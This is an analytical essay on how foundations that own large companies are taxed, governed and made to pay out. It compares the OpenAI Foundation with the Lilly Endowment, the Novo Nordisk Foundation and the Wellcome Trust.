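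By the 1960s some families were using foundations to avoid estate tax on their companies while keeping control of them. Congress worried that the trustees of these foundations would put the company first and keep shares that earned the charity very little.

A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift or bequest has five years to sell the excess. The IRS can allow five more years if the gift was unusually large and the foundation has tried to sell. A holding of 2% or less is always allowed, and the limit rises to 35% if unrelated people control the company.

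If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, it would far exceed the limit. Treasury regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, and the Foundation's Class N stock carries all of that power at OpenAI. The Foundation would probably have to give up control of the company, but it might keep most of its wealth, because a private foundation may hold any amount of non-voting stock if its disqualified persons together hold no more than 20% of the votes.

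Since 2018 there has also been an exception for a foundation that owns all of a company's voting stock. According to PolicyRisk, a site that reproduces the tax code, the foundation must not have bought its holding, the company must pay its net operating income to the foundation within 120 days of the end of the year, and a majority of the foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation fails the last condition, and OpenAI is not going to pay it all its profits.

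The limit could also affect the pledges by Anthropic's founders. If all seven gave their shares to one private foundation, all seven would be disqualified persons. Together they control 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, far above the limit, and the foundation would have five years to sell its Anthropic shares. If each founder set up a separate foundation, the law would probably count only about a seventh of those votes, or 7%, toward each foundation's limit, so each could keep its shares. Donor-advised funds, which many of Anthropic's employees use, face the same holdings limit but have no minimum payout.

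### Self-dealing and reckless investments

With narrow exceptions, private foundations may not buy from, sell to, lend to or borrow from their disqualified persons, even at a fair price. Before 1969 such deals were legal if the price was fair, but the IRS struggled to prove when it wasn't. The new rule was so strict that it caused problems, and Congress suspended it for some sales of shares during 1978. According to a note in the U.S. Code (2015), people could buy stock from a private foundation that year if they paid at least market value and had given the foundation little or nothing.

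The rule would restrict some of the ways the OpenAI Foundation could raise cash. If OpenAI had donated enough to count as a large donor, it could not buy back shares from the Foundation in a private deal, even at a generous price. It could still buy them by making an offer on the same terms to every holder of those shares. For a public charity, the law penalises insiders only if they get more than fair value, so a private buyback at a properly tested price would be legal.

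A private foundation also pays a tax if it makes investments that endanger its charitable work. The tax is meant to stop trustees from gambling with money that the public has subsidised through tax relief. The IRS judges an investment by what the trustees knew when they made it, so a sensible investment that later fails is not a violation. The rule does not cover shares that a donor gives to the foundation, so a family foundation can keep all its money in donated shares of the founder's company indefinitely without breaking it.

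### The Lilly Endowment

J.K. Lilly Sr. and his two sons created the Lilly Endowment in Indianapolis in 1937 with shares in their drug company, Eli Lilly. Those shares are still its "financial bedrock", according to its 2025 annual report (Lilly Endowment (2026)). The endowment is a private foundation with its own board and staff, and it owns less than 10% of the company, so only the payout rule puts pressure on it to sell.

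Eli Lilly's weight-loss and diabetes drugs have made it one of the world's most valuable companies. Lilly Endowment's assets rose 29% in 2024 to $79.9 billion, and it gave away $2.3 billion that year. Bloomberg's *Lilly Endowment Hits $80 Billion, Topping Gates as Largest in US* (2025) calculated that it would have to give nearly $3.6 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. At the required 5%, that implies average assets of about $72 billion, which is consistent with a rise from $62 billion to $79.9 billion over the year. The rise reached grantees with a delay because the requirement uses monthly average assets and allows an extra year to pay.

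Dividends cover only a small part of this. Eli Lilly paid $6 a share in 2025, or about $555 million on the Endowment's 92.5 million shares (InsuranceNewsNet, *Stock Surge Boosts Lilly Endowment to $100 Billion in Assets*). The Endowment had to raise most of the other $3 billion by selling shares, which it appears to do in small amounts. It sold about $48 million of stock on 13 November 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy's *LILLY ENDOWMENT INC* (2025), and filed similar reports on the business days before and after. It was still reporting then as an owner of more than 10% of the company, but by the end of December it held 92.2 million shares, or 9.8% (PortfolioSavvy, 2026).

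Six months later the Endowment held 90.4 million shares, according to SentiSense's *Lilly Endowment*. The 1.8 million shares it no longer held were worth about $2.2 billion at the end of June, roughly a tenth of what Rule 144 would let a controlling holder sell over two quarters. The remaining shares were worth $108.4 billion, more than the whole Endowment was worth in late 2025. A foundation can sell about 2% of its shares in six months and still get richer if the share price rises enough to offset the sales.

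The Endowment sells shares to pay for grants, not to buy other investments, so the payout rule hasn't made it more diversified. In June 2026, Eli Lilly was the only US-listed stock it reported. A disaster at Eli Lilly would hurt both the Endowment and its grantees, though decades of compulsory giving would already have reached people.

### How the OpenAI Foundation remains a public charity

The OpenAI Foundation has no such requirement, because it passes a test of public support. The test compares public support with total support over five years. Total support includes donations, interest and dividends. Donations from ordinary donors count as public support, but only up to 2% of total support per donor. Grants from governments and from other publicly supported charities usually count in full. A charity passes if public support is at least a third of total support. It can also pass with as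 little as 10% if other evidence, such as a broad fundraising programme, shows that it depends on the public.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 contains the calculation for 2020 to 2024:

$7.69 million public support ÷ $8.87 million total support = 86.75%

The Foundation passed easily, although it received only $4,433 in donations in 2024. Nearly all its public support came in two years, 2020 and 2023. Its total support was also small, because its claim on OpenAI's future profits had not yet produced any income. The return does not list that claim as a major investment. The nonprofit gave $7.6 million in 2024, about a third of the $22.7 million in assets on its books at the start of the year. A payout rate calculated from that return would have made it look unusually generous.

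Now that the Foundation owns shares worth well over $100 billion, how it gets cash from them could affect its tax status. Dividends count as support, but not as public support. On the 2020 to 2024 figures, about $14 million in dividends would have pushed the public share of the Foundation's support below one third, and about $68 million would have pushed it below 10%. Both amounts are tiny compared with its stake. Gains from selling shares don't count as support of either kind, so the Foundation could sell $10 billion of OpenAI stock without affecting the test.

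The problem would come from reinvesting the money. If the Foundation put $10 billion into bonds paying 4%, it would receive $400 million a year in interest, and its public support would fall to about 2% of its total support. A foundation that sold shares to make its endowment safer could therefore lose its public charity status, unless it chose investments that paid little income or spent the money quickly.

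A large donation from OpenAI would cause a similar problem. If the company gave $1 billion, all of it would count as support but only about $20 million would count as public support, so the public share of the Foundation's support would fall below 3%. Charities can ask to exclude "unusual" gifts, but it is doubtful that a gift from a company the charity controls would qualify. The Foundation therefore has a tax reason to raise cash by selling shares or borrowing, neither of which counts as support. This is weak evidence that it paid for its 2026 grants in one of those ways.

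A charity loses its status only after failing the test two years running, and it may qualify in other ways. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar at UCLA, argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity after the recapitalisation. One other way to qualify is as a "supporting organisation", which exists to help other public charities. Some supporting organisations must pay out at least 3.5% of their assets or 85% of their income, whichever is greater. Congress has therefore already imposed a payout rule on some public charities funded by their investments.

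### Would a 5% rule suit the OpenAI Foundation?

| Measure | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation's grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Spending goal announced in March 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Minimum for some supporting organisations | $5.85 billion | 3.5% |
| Minimum for a private foundation | $8.35 billion | 5% |

For 2025, a private foundation would owe the 5% only for the 65 days it owned the shares, or about $1.5 billion, payable by the end of 2026. The Foundation's spending over the two years is far below that. Almost all of the $41 million came from a single $40.5 million round, described in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Only the 2026 grants it has already paid would count, because an approved grant generally doesn't count under the payout rule until the foundation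 pays it.

The case for applying the rule is that the OpenAI Foundation looks much more like the Lilly Endowment than like a charity that raises money from the public. It has one source of wealth and hardly any donors, and it pays no tax when it sells shares at a profit. Not For Private Gain points out the gap between the foundation's $1 billion goal and the 5% that a private foundation would have to spend. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, told the Chronicle that the OpenAI Foundation's first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money."

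The usual reply is that a 5% payout suits endowments that produce cash or hold shares they can easily sell. The OpenAI Foundation has neither. To pay out $8.35 billion this year, it would have needed to sell more stock than OpenAI's staff sold in the October 2025 tender offer, and to get the company's consent. Buyers who knew that the law required it to sell would offer less. Because the payout is based on average assets over a year, a crash could also make it harder to meet. If OpenAI's valuation halved just after a year in which the Foundation's assets averaged $167 billion, the Foundation would still owe $8.35 billion, or 10% of what was left.

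This reply is persuasive for now, but it justifies a slower start rather than no minimum. The discount for shares that are hard to sell would reduce the $8.35 billion to about $7.5 billion. Under the start-up allowance, the cash requirement for the first full year would be about $1.7 billion before the discount. That is more than the Foundation's goal, but it could raise the money by selling less than 1% of its shares. Most of the difficulty goes away once OpenAI is listed, because Rule 144 would let the Foundation sell $8.5 billion of shares in a single quarter, which is more than the law would require it to spend in a year.

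The stronger objection is that if the IRS reclassified the Foundation as a private foundation, the holdings limit would apply as well as the payout rule, and the Foundation would probably have to give up its power to appoint OpenAI's directors. Critics who want the nonprofit to restrain the company would then lose more than they gained. A separate payout requirement, like the one for supporting organisations, would avoid this, but it would need a new law or an agreement with the state attorneys general.

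*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2025), a paper by law professors comparing American and European law, finds that US law restricts private foundations severely but lets other nonprofits control companies with few safeguards. It recommends lighter rules where a business only earns money for a charity, and stronger protection against outside investors where the business itself is supposed to pursue a social mission.

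### State duties to invest with care

The OpenAI Foundation has duties under state law, whatever its tax class. California and Delaware have both adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a model law that governs how charities invest. Directors must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. They must consider the charity's needs, the risk of the whole portfolio and the effects of inflation, and decide within a reasonable time whether to keep the property they receive. The model law also requires them to diversify, unless they reasonably determine that, because of special circumstances, not diversifying would better serve the fund's purposes.

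Directors could cite several special circumstances to justify holding one stock. The donor may have wanted the charity to keep it, as often happens with family companies. The charity may need the shares to control a business that serves its mission, or may be unable to sell them without a heavy loss. Control is a weak reason at OpenAI, because the Foundation's control does not depend on its ordinary shares. The risk of a heavy loss is a reasonable justification today, but will be much weaker once OpenAI's shares are listed.

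OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defended the concentration on different grounds, saying in the announcement quoted by the Chronicle that the Foundation's stake becomes more valuable as the company succeeds. Like any founder's stock, the stake also loses value if the company does badly. Under the duty to diversify, directors must set aside their confidence in one company unless something about the charity's purpose justifies the risk. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, plans to press the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse.

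The Foundation might also argue that the duty does not apply. The model law excludes "program-related" assets, which a charity holds mainly to carry out its purpose and not as an investment. Class N stock fits that description well because it lets the Foundation steer OpenAI, but the ordinary shares do not, since Taylor presents them as the source of money for grants. No court appears to have decided how the exclusion applies to a charity with two kinds of stock in the same company.

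Even if the duty applies, it is loose. It sets no percentage or deadline and carries no automatic tax. Courts usually look at whether the directors considered the question carefully, so a board that kept every share would have a decent defence if it had taken advice and recorded its reasons. The model law also doesn't make a charity spend more. A foundation could sell all its OpenAI stock, buy a sensible mix of investments and still give away very little.

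### The attorneys general and their agreements

Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for managing its money badly, but state attorneys general can. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state even when the charity was incorporated elsewhere. An attorney general can ask a court to remove directors, recover money or block a transaction. An attorney general can also delay a sale by intervening, as Pennsylvania's did at the Hershey Trust.

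The two officials had a great deal of influence over OpenAI in 2025, when the company wanted them not to object to its recapitalisation, and they used most of it on safety and who controls the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 numbered terms, and none of them sets a minimum payout, a timetable for grants, a limit on selling ordinary shares or a duty to diversify. The memorandum does not include the Foundation's $25 billion commitment, so failing to spend that money would not breach the agreement.

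Some of the terms relate indirectly to spending. The Foundation's board must carry out its charitable purpose and act with loyalty and care, as Delaware law already required. The company also promised the Foundation free staff and resources, and if they disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. That is a strong right, but the memorandum's examples are all things like research, AI models and employees' time, so it probably doesn't let the Foundation demand cash.

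Delaware's announcement contains no rule on spending, selling or diversifying either. One stated aim was to let the nonprofit "sustain its mission far into the future", which sounds more like a reason to preserve wealth than to spend it soon. Not For Private Gain's term-by-term comparison of the two states' agreements lists no financial requirement that appears only in Delaware's.

The attorneys general still have some room to act. Members of a committee of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and the attorney general could use these meetings to ask for a spending plan. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree, but it does not prevent a lawsuit over neglect of charitable assets, because the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights". Without a legal minimum for spending, such a case would be hard to win. The state would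 have to persuade a judge that the board had failed in its duty even though it had granted hundreds of millions of dollars and could describe plans to grant billions.

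## How the Novo Nordisk Foundation lives on dividends

Danish law lets a charitable foundation control a large company permanently, which US law has mostly kept private foundations from doing since 1969. The biggest example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, controls Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and Novonesis, which makes enzymes and microbes for industry. The foundation's assets were worth 694 billion Danish kroner (DKK) at the end of 2025, or about $109 billion according to Novo Holdings, the investment company that manages them. That is about two thirds of the OpenAI Foundation's reported wealth. The Novo Nordisk Foundation paid its grantees about $1.2 billion in 2025 without selling any Novo Nordisk shares.

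### Shares that the Foundation may not sell

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is what Danes call an enterprise foundation. It has no owners or members, its board elects most of its own successors, and the Danish Business Authority supervises it. The arrangement dates from the 1920s, when a foundation took ownership of a Danish insulin laboratory. A rival company, Novo, came under its own foundation in 1951, and the two sides merged in 1989. Lars Rebien Sørensen (2026), who chairs both the Foundation and Novo Nordisk, describes this history in *Hvordan sikrer erhvervsdrivende fonde vækst, innovation og kapital*.

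The first purpose listed in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's statutes is to provide a stable basis for its companies' business and research. Supporting medical research and other good causes comes after that. US lawmakers saw trustees' loyalty to a company as a danger, but in Denmark it is one of their duties.

The Foundation's control comes from two classes of Novo Nordisk stock. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* gives the amounts: DKK 107.5 million of A shares at face value, all of which Novo Holdings owns, and DKK 339 million of B shares, which trade on the stock market. An A share has ten times the votes of a B share with the same face value, so the A shares' part of the vote is:

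(107.5 × 10) ÷ (107.5 × 10 + 339) = 76%

The A shares are only 24% of the company's capital. Novo Holdings also owns B shares, which bring its total to 28.1% of the capital and 77.3% of the votes, according to Novo Holdings' *Annual Report 2025*. At Novonesis it has 25.5% of the capital and 63.4% of the votes.

The statutes require the Foundation to own Novo Holdings for as long as the Foundation exists, and to stop Novo Holdings from selling any A shares in either company. Novo Holdings may sell B shares freely. About 86% of its stake in Novo Nordisk consists of A shares, so it can never sell roughly DKK 350 billion of the DKK 407 billion it held there at the end of 2025.

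The Foundation could give up control if Novo Nordisk needed to merge or raise capital to stay competitive, but only with the consent of the Danish foundation authority and two thirds of the Foundation's board. Two thirds of the board could also vote to amend the ban, subject to Danish law.

The Foundation needs dividends because it cannot sell the shares that hold most of its wealth without also giving up votes. The OpenAI Foundation does not face this choice, because its Class N stock gives it votes that are separate from its wealth.

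### From company profit to grant

Novo Nordisk made a net profit of DKK 102 billion in 2025 on sales of DKK 309 billion. It normally pays out about half its profit as dividends. For 2024 it earned DKK 22.63 a share and planned to pay DKK 11.40, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Novo Holdings receives about 28% of Novo Nordisk's dividends. In 2025 it collected DKK 15.4 billion in dividends from the two companies.

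Buybacks are the other source of income. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which Novo Holdings owns 28, and the company buys back and cancels ten. If Novo Holdings sells 2.8 of the ten, it raises cash and still owns 28% of the company (25.2 of the remaining 90 shares). Sales of this kind provided about half of Novo Holdings' income from the companies in 2021 and 2022, and 44% in 2024.

Because Novo Holdings may not sell A shares, it can sell only B shares in buybacks. It held about DKK 58 billion of Novo Nordisk B shares at the end of 2025, enough for about six more years at the 2024 pace. Its income from buybacks is therefore less permanent than its dividends.

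Novo Holdings doesn't pass all this money on. It invests much of it in shares in more than 170 companies, mostly in the life sciences, and in bonds, property and infrastructure. These investments were worth DKK 238 billion at the end of 2025. Over the past ten years, about half of Novo Holdings' results have come from them and half from the two companies, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. Dividends therefore built up the other investments, which now supply a large part of the Foundation's income.

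Novo Holdings then pays a dividend to the Foundation, which was DKK 6 billion in 2025. In 2022 it paid DKK 38 billion, more than six times the previous year's amount. The Foundation needed only a fraction of that for grants and had lent DKK 30 billion to Novo Holdings by the end of the year, according to the Foundation's *Annual Report 2022*. The loan works like a savings account, and its balance had fallen to DKK 19.4 billion by the end of 2025. That year the Foundation awarded DKK 10.8 billion in grants after adjustments but made a profit of DKK 8 billion, and its reserves covered the difference.

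Other Danish foundations also keep reserves. According to Villum Fonden's *Årsregnskab 2023*, the foundation's grants depend largely on the dividend from one company, VKR Holding, and are backed by a large holding of securities. In 2023 Villum raised its grants by about 10%, while the money it had set aside for later fell by 17%.

### Grants through a boom and a crash

Sales of Wegovy and its sister drug Ozempic made Novo Nordisk Europe's most valuable company for a time. The table shows the flow of money from 2020 onwards, in billions of kroner.

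| Year | Assets at year end | Income from the companies | Grants awarded | Grants paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 457 | 13 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 2021 | 697 | 14 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| 2022 | 805 | 14 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 2023 | 1,114 | 19 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| 2024 | 1,060 | 23 | 8.1 | about 7.0 |
| 2025 | 694 | 15 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 2026 (forecast) | | | 11.9 | up to 9.8 |

Most of the figures come from the two 2025 annual reports and earlier reports, including Novo Holdings' *Performance Report 2024* and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Grant Report 2020*. The payment figures for 2023 and 2024 are less certain. The 2023 figure comes from wiki.ronlab.site's *Novo Nordisk Foundation*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The 2024 figure of about DKK 7 billion is inferred from the Foundation's statement that its costs were 7.2% of payments and 6.2% of awards. The awards exclude what the Foundation calls philanthropic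 investments, which added DKK 0.9 billion in 2025 and about DKK 2 billion in 2024.

As the share price rose between 2020 and 2023, the Foundation's assets grew by 144%, while the grants it paid grew by 26%. Its payout rate fell from 1% to about 0.5%, and it awarded less in 2022 than in 2021 although its assets had grown. Grants followed the companies' payments to the Foundation more closely than the companies' value, since a rising share price gives the Foundation no cash.

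The Foundation's assets fell by 38% between 2023 and 2025 as the share price dropped, but it paid out about a third more. Over the whole five years, its assets grew by 52% and its payments by 67%, so the grants eventually caught up with the growth in assets.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this record. First, grants often run for several years, so the amount paid in 2025 partly reflects promises made when the shares were expensive. At the end of 2025, the Foundation owed DKK 26.8 billion in unpaid grants, about three and a half years of payments. Second, dividends rose by 19% in 2025 despite the crash. Novo Holdings' total income from the companies fell by a third that year because Novo Nordisk bought back no shares (Novo Holdings, 2026). We don't yet know what the Foundation would do if Novo Nordisk halved its dividend for several years.

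The forecast for 2026 may also be too high. The Foundation expected to pay up to DKK 7.5 billion in 2023 but seems to have paid about 5.8 billion. A similar shortfall in 2026 would leave payments at about their 2025 level.

The Foundation's stability comes with a low payout. From 2021 to 2025 the two companies paid Novo Holdings DKK 85 billion, and the Foundation paid grantees about DKK 31 billion. A 5% payout rule like the American one would have required roughly DKK 35 billion in 2025 alone, measured on year-end assets. The companies' payments would not have covered a 5% payout in any year in the table. Such a rule would have forced the Foundation to use up its other investments and eventually sell shares that its statutes forbid it to sell.

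Because of the ban, the Foundation also could not sell most of its stake when the share price was near its peak. Its Novo Nordisk shares were worth DKK 375 billion less at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, a drop equal to nearly fifty years of grants at the 2025 rate.

### The replacement of Novo Nordisk's board

A foundation that cannot sell a failing company has to try to fix it. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing customers to rivals, mainly Eli Lilly, and its shares lost almost half their value. In May, after talks between the chairs of the Foundation and the company, the company's board announced that it would replace the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen. Sørensen, who had run the company until 2016, joined the board as an observer.

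Novo Nordisk announced on 21 October that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would leave, after its board and the Foundation's board disagreed about who should direct the company. According to the company, its board had proposed adding some new skills while keeping continuity, but the Foundation wanted a much wider change. Sørensen responded that the old board had been too slow to recognise how the US market was changing. The Foundation says more mildly in its annual report that several directors chose to step down over the board's future composition.

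The directors who left could not realistically have won a shareholder vote, because the Foundation controls 77% of the votes. On 14 November, less than four weeks after the dispute became public, shareholders elected a new board with Sørensen as chair. He stepped down as chair of Novo Holdings the same day.

The Foundation acknowledges that having one person chair both it and the company breaks the group's own governance principles. It says Sørensen will stay for no more than two to three years, to support the new management and find a successor. In the meantime, only half the members of two important board committees count as independent, where Danish guidelines recommend a majority, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate Governance Report 2025*.

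Novo Nordisk forecast that its sales and operating profit would both fall by 4 to 12% in 2026. In February its market value reached its lowest point since before US regulators approved Wegovy in June 2021, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled*. This is poor evidence against the new board, whose members had been in office for three months and had inherited most of the problems. The company planned to resume buybacks, which would restore some of the Foundation's lost income.

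The episode is good evidence that a foundation can use its control quickly when it wants to. It doesn't show whether the Foundation was right, or which of the two roles in its statutes it was acting in, a charity protecting its income or an owner protecting its company.

### Do foundation-owned companies perform worse?

Many economists would expect foundation-owned companies to perform worse than others, because nobody personally profits when they do well, so their managers may face less pressure to perform. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has tested this for about three decades, mostly on Danish companies, because Denmark has an unusually large number owned by foundations.

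*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that the foundation-owned companies among Denmark's 300 largest did no worse than companies owned by families or by many small shareholders. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Caspar Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange were at least as profitable as the others, and that their shares did somewhat better after an adjustment for risk.

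Thomsen and three colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other Danish companies. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote a survival rate of 60% after 40 years, against 10% for other companies.

Those survival figures probably exaggerate the effect of foundation ownership. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so companies that fail in their first years seldom enter the foundation group. A foundation with most of the votes can also refuse a takeover offer, so its company stays independent and counts as surviving in cases where other shareholders might have sold for a good price. Comparing companies of the same age, size and industry removes part of the first problem, but it can't remove differences in the founders'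 characters or in the quality of the businesses they gave away.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen (2013) compared 113 Danish foundation-owned companies with each other over the period 2003 to 2008. Companies did better where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's, for example because fewer people sat on both.

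This is the most relevant finding for OpenAI, whose two boards largely overlap. But poor results could also lead to overlapping boards. Novo Nordisk's results worsened before the Foundation's chair joined the company's board. If foundations often react like this, overlapping boards would go with poor results even if the overlap did no harm. The findings also come from mature companies that sell things like medicine, beer and roof windows, and few of them needed to raise billions from outside investors every year.

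### Could AI companies pay for giving out of profits?

Novo Nordisk can support a foundation because it makes large profits year after year and doesn't need to reinvest all of them. OpenAI, by contrast, had an operating loss of $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to The Information, and was still losing money in late 2026, when its annualised revenue was about $50 billion.

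Novo's figures give a rough idea of how much OpenAI would have to earn to pay similar dividends. In 2025, Novo Holdings received dividends equal to 1.8% of the value of its shares in its two companies at the start of the year. At that rate, OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, would pay its shareholders about $16 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation would receive about $3.5 billion of that, several times its $1 billion spending goal. If OpenAI paid out half its profit, as Novo Nordisk does, it would need about $31 billion in annual profit. At Novo Nordisk's net profit margin of 33%, that would take about $95 billion in annual revenue.

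OpenAI could plausibly reach that much revenue within a few years, but matching Novo's margin would be harder. A patent protects a successful drug from copies for years, and each extra dose costs little to make. An AI model can fall behind its competitors within months, and the company has to buy more computing to train the next one. OpenAI could probably make a profit sooner by cutting that spending, but it would risk losing customers to Anthropic or Google. Dividends on Novo's scale therefore depend on competition between AI companies easing, or on one of them getting far enough ahead to spend less on training.

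Novo Nordisk also invests heavily, but it can still afford to pay dividends. Its free cash flow in 2024 was minus DKK 14.7 billion, according to its *Annual Report 2024*, because it spent more on its business and acquisitions than its operations brought in. It still raised its dividend by 21%. Lenders will cover a gap like that for a company earning DKK 100 billion a year, but OpenAI has no such earnings to borrow against.

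Anthropic's spending commitments for the year to September 2027 equal about 60% of what it raised in November. Its charitable structure is also poorly suited to dividends. The Public Benefit Fund's 5% of any dividend would only move money within Anthropic, and the other 95% would go to outside shareholders and staff. Dividends would help charity more if the founders had already given away the shares they have pledged, because the charities holding those shares would receive income without having to sell them.

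AI foundations could copy the Danish model's reserve sooner than any other part of it. Novo Holdings began building this reserve of other investments around 2000, long before the obesity drugs, and it let the Foundation keep its promises when buybacks stopped in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has no dividends to save, so it could build a reserve only by selling shares or accepting gifts from the company.

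## How Wellcome and others sold their founding companies

The Wellcome Trust in Britain, like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, was set up to own a drug company permanently. Between 1986 and 1995 it sold nearly all of that company. It now has about £40 billion in many different investments and is one of the world's largest funders of medical research.

### Getting permission to sell

Henry Wellcome, an American who built a medicines business in London, died in 1936 and left all its shares to the Wellcome Trust. For the next fifty years the Trust owned the whole company and had no other assets, according to The Independent's *Charity and company move along diverging routes*.

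Counsell (1993) reported in *Wellcome sees shares plunge* that by the 1980s the trustees worried about having all the Trust's wealth in one company. They prepared slowly for a sale. Wellcome Collection's *The Wellcome Trust Flotation Dossier Volume 21* lists legal papers on the Trust's investment powers from December 1983 and February 1984, and a report a year later by the merchant bank Robert Fleming on ways to sell.

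The company listed on the London stock market in February 1986. The offer document, which Wellcome Collection catalogues as *Wellcome plc* (1986), covered up to 210.8 million shares at £1.20 each, or about £253 million. The trustees and the company sold the shares jointly, so the Trust did not receive all of the money. According to The Independent, the sale covered 21% of the shares, and another motive for it was that the company wanted listed shares it could use to pay for acquisitions.

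Buyers in 1986 made large gains, as the shares were worth about £8 six years later. The Trust also gained because it had kept about three quarters of the company, but the rise undid much of its diversification. By 1992 Wellcome shares made up about 95% of the Trust's income-producing assets, according to Wellcome Collection's *The Wellcome Trust International Share Offer Dossier*.

Henry Wellcome's will did not allow the large further sale that the trustees now wanted, so they applied to the High Court, which can use its special powers over charities to change the terms of a will. On 30 April 1992, the court allowed the Trust to cut its stake from 73.6% to 25% by selling up to 417 million shares (The Pharma Letter, *Wellcome sell-off sanctioned*, 1992).

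### The 1992 sale

The trustees planned to sell 330 million shares that July for about £3 billion. Several other companies' share offers had flopped, and Connon (1992) reported in *Wellcome sale faces a tough final week* that Wellcome's own shares had slipped from £9.15 at the launch to £8.70. They were at £8.26 when the offer closed. Investors told Robert Fleming how many shares they wanted and at what price, and the Trust refused to accept less than £8, according to The Independent's *Wellcome heads for success*.

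The Wellcome Trust sold about 270 million shares at £8 each, raising £2.2 billion and reducing its stake to about 40%. The same shares would have raised about £310 million more at the launch price, though a falling market explains part of the difference. Thapar (1994) recalled in *Charity finds a place in the market* that the trustees had sold "amid a welter of criticism".

Sir Roger Gibbs, the City banker who chaired the Trust, put all the proceeds into shares of other large companies within about six weeks. Days later Britain left the European exchange rate system, interest rates fell, and share prices rose for 18 months.

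### What diversification earned

By July 1994 the Trust's other shares had grown from £2.5 billion to £3.3 billion, a gain of 32%, while Wellcome's share price had fallen to about £6.45. These figures can be used to estimate how much the Trust gained by selling at a good price and how much it gained from its new investments.

| What the Trust could have done with the 270 million shares | Value in July 1994 |
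| --- | --- |
| Kept them | £1.74 billion |
| Sold them at £8 and held the cash | £2.16 billion |
| Sold them at £8 and bought other shares | £2.85 billion |

About £420 million of the benefit therefore came from the sale price, and about £690 million from the new investments. Much of the £690 million was luck, because Gibbs could not have known that Britain would leave the exchange rate system just after he finished buying.

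The advantage did not last. In March 1995 a takeover offer valued Wellcome's shares at £10.49 each. At that price the 270 million shares would have been worth £2.83 billion, almost exactly what the reinvested money had been worth the previous summer. On these figures, the Trust would have been about as rich if it had sold nothing in 1992 and waited for the takeover, but it would have run a much greater risk. In a single day in April 1993, a fall in Wellcome's shares cost the Trust £200 million, nearly a year's income.

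The sale had a clearer effect on income. Wellcome paid small dividends, while the shares Gibbs bought yielded around 5%, or about £110 million a year on £2.2 billion. The Trust expected to have about £220 million to spend the following year, double its resources in 1992, according to The Independent's *Trust hopes to end 'brain drain'*. Part of the money paid for the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, which later sequenced about a third of the human genome.

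### The sale to Glaxo

In January 1995 Glaxo, a larger British drugmaker, offered £8.9 billion ($13.9 billion) for Wellcome, according to The Pharma Letter's *Glaxo bids L8.9 billion to take over Wellcome*. The Trust had already agreed to accept the offer for its 39.5% stake, provided that the High Court approved. Glaxo offered mostly cash, with some of its own shares. Wellcome's shares had closed at £6.88 before the announcement, so at £10.49 a share, the takeover premium made up about £1.2 billion of the roughly £3.5 billion that the Trust received.

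Wellcome's board fought the bid and approached 30 other possible buyers. Its chairman, John Robb, said that two of them had walked away from a deal worth about £500 million more to shareholders because the Trust would not promise to accept it. The Trust's agreement with Glaxo prevented it from committing to any other buyer (Stevenson, *Wellcome surrenders to Glaxo*, 1995). The Trust's share of the extra money would have been about £200 million. That is more than the £156 million it expected to spend on medical research that year (Times Higher Education, *Wellcome's sale boosts balances*, 1995).

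Glaxo's advisers replied that there would have been no bid without the binding agreement. The Trust said it had remained committed to accepting the highest offer. The binding agreement probably both brought in a good bid and discouraged a better one.

The largest staff union feared heavy job losses, and Stevenson reported that the merger could eliminate up to 15,000 jobs worldwide. The union and the company both submitted evidence to the High Court, which allowed the sale anyway. Some scientists worried about the Trust's influence. Colin Dollery, dean of medicine at London University, told Times Higher Education that it would have "immense power" over British research.

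| Date | Assets | Available to spend in a year | Share of assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1992, before the second sale | about £6.1 billion | about £110 million | 1.8% |
| July 1994 | £5.5 billion | about £220 million | 4.0% |
| 1999, after the sale to Glaxo | £12 billion | £400 million | 3.3% |
| Now | about £40 billion | about £1.6 billion | 4% |

The 1992 asset figure is an estimate from the share price. The 1999 figures come from Guinness World Records' *Largest medical charity*, and the latest spending figure is the yearly average of Wellcome's 2022 plan to spend £16 billion over ten years. Spending took longer to rise than income. In 1995 the Trust spent £156 million on research, well below its income of £220 million.

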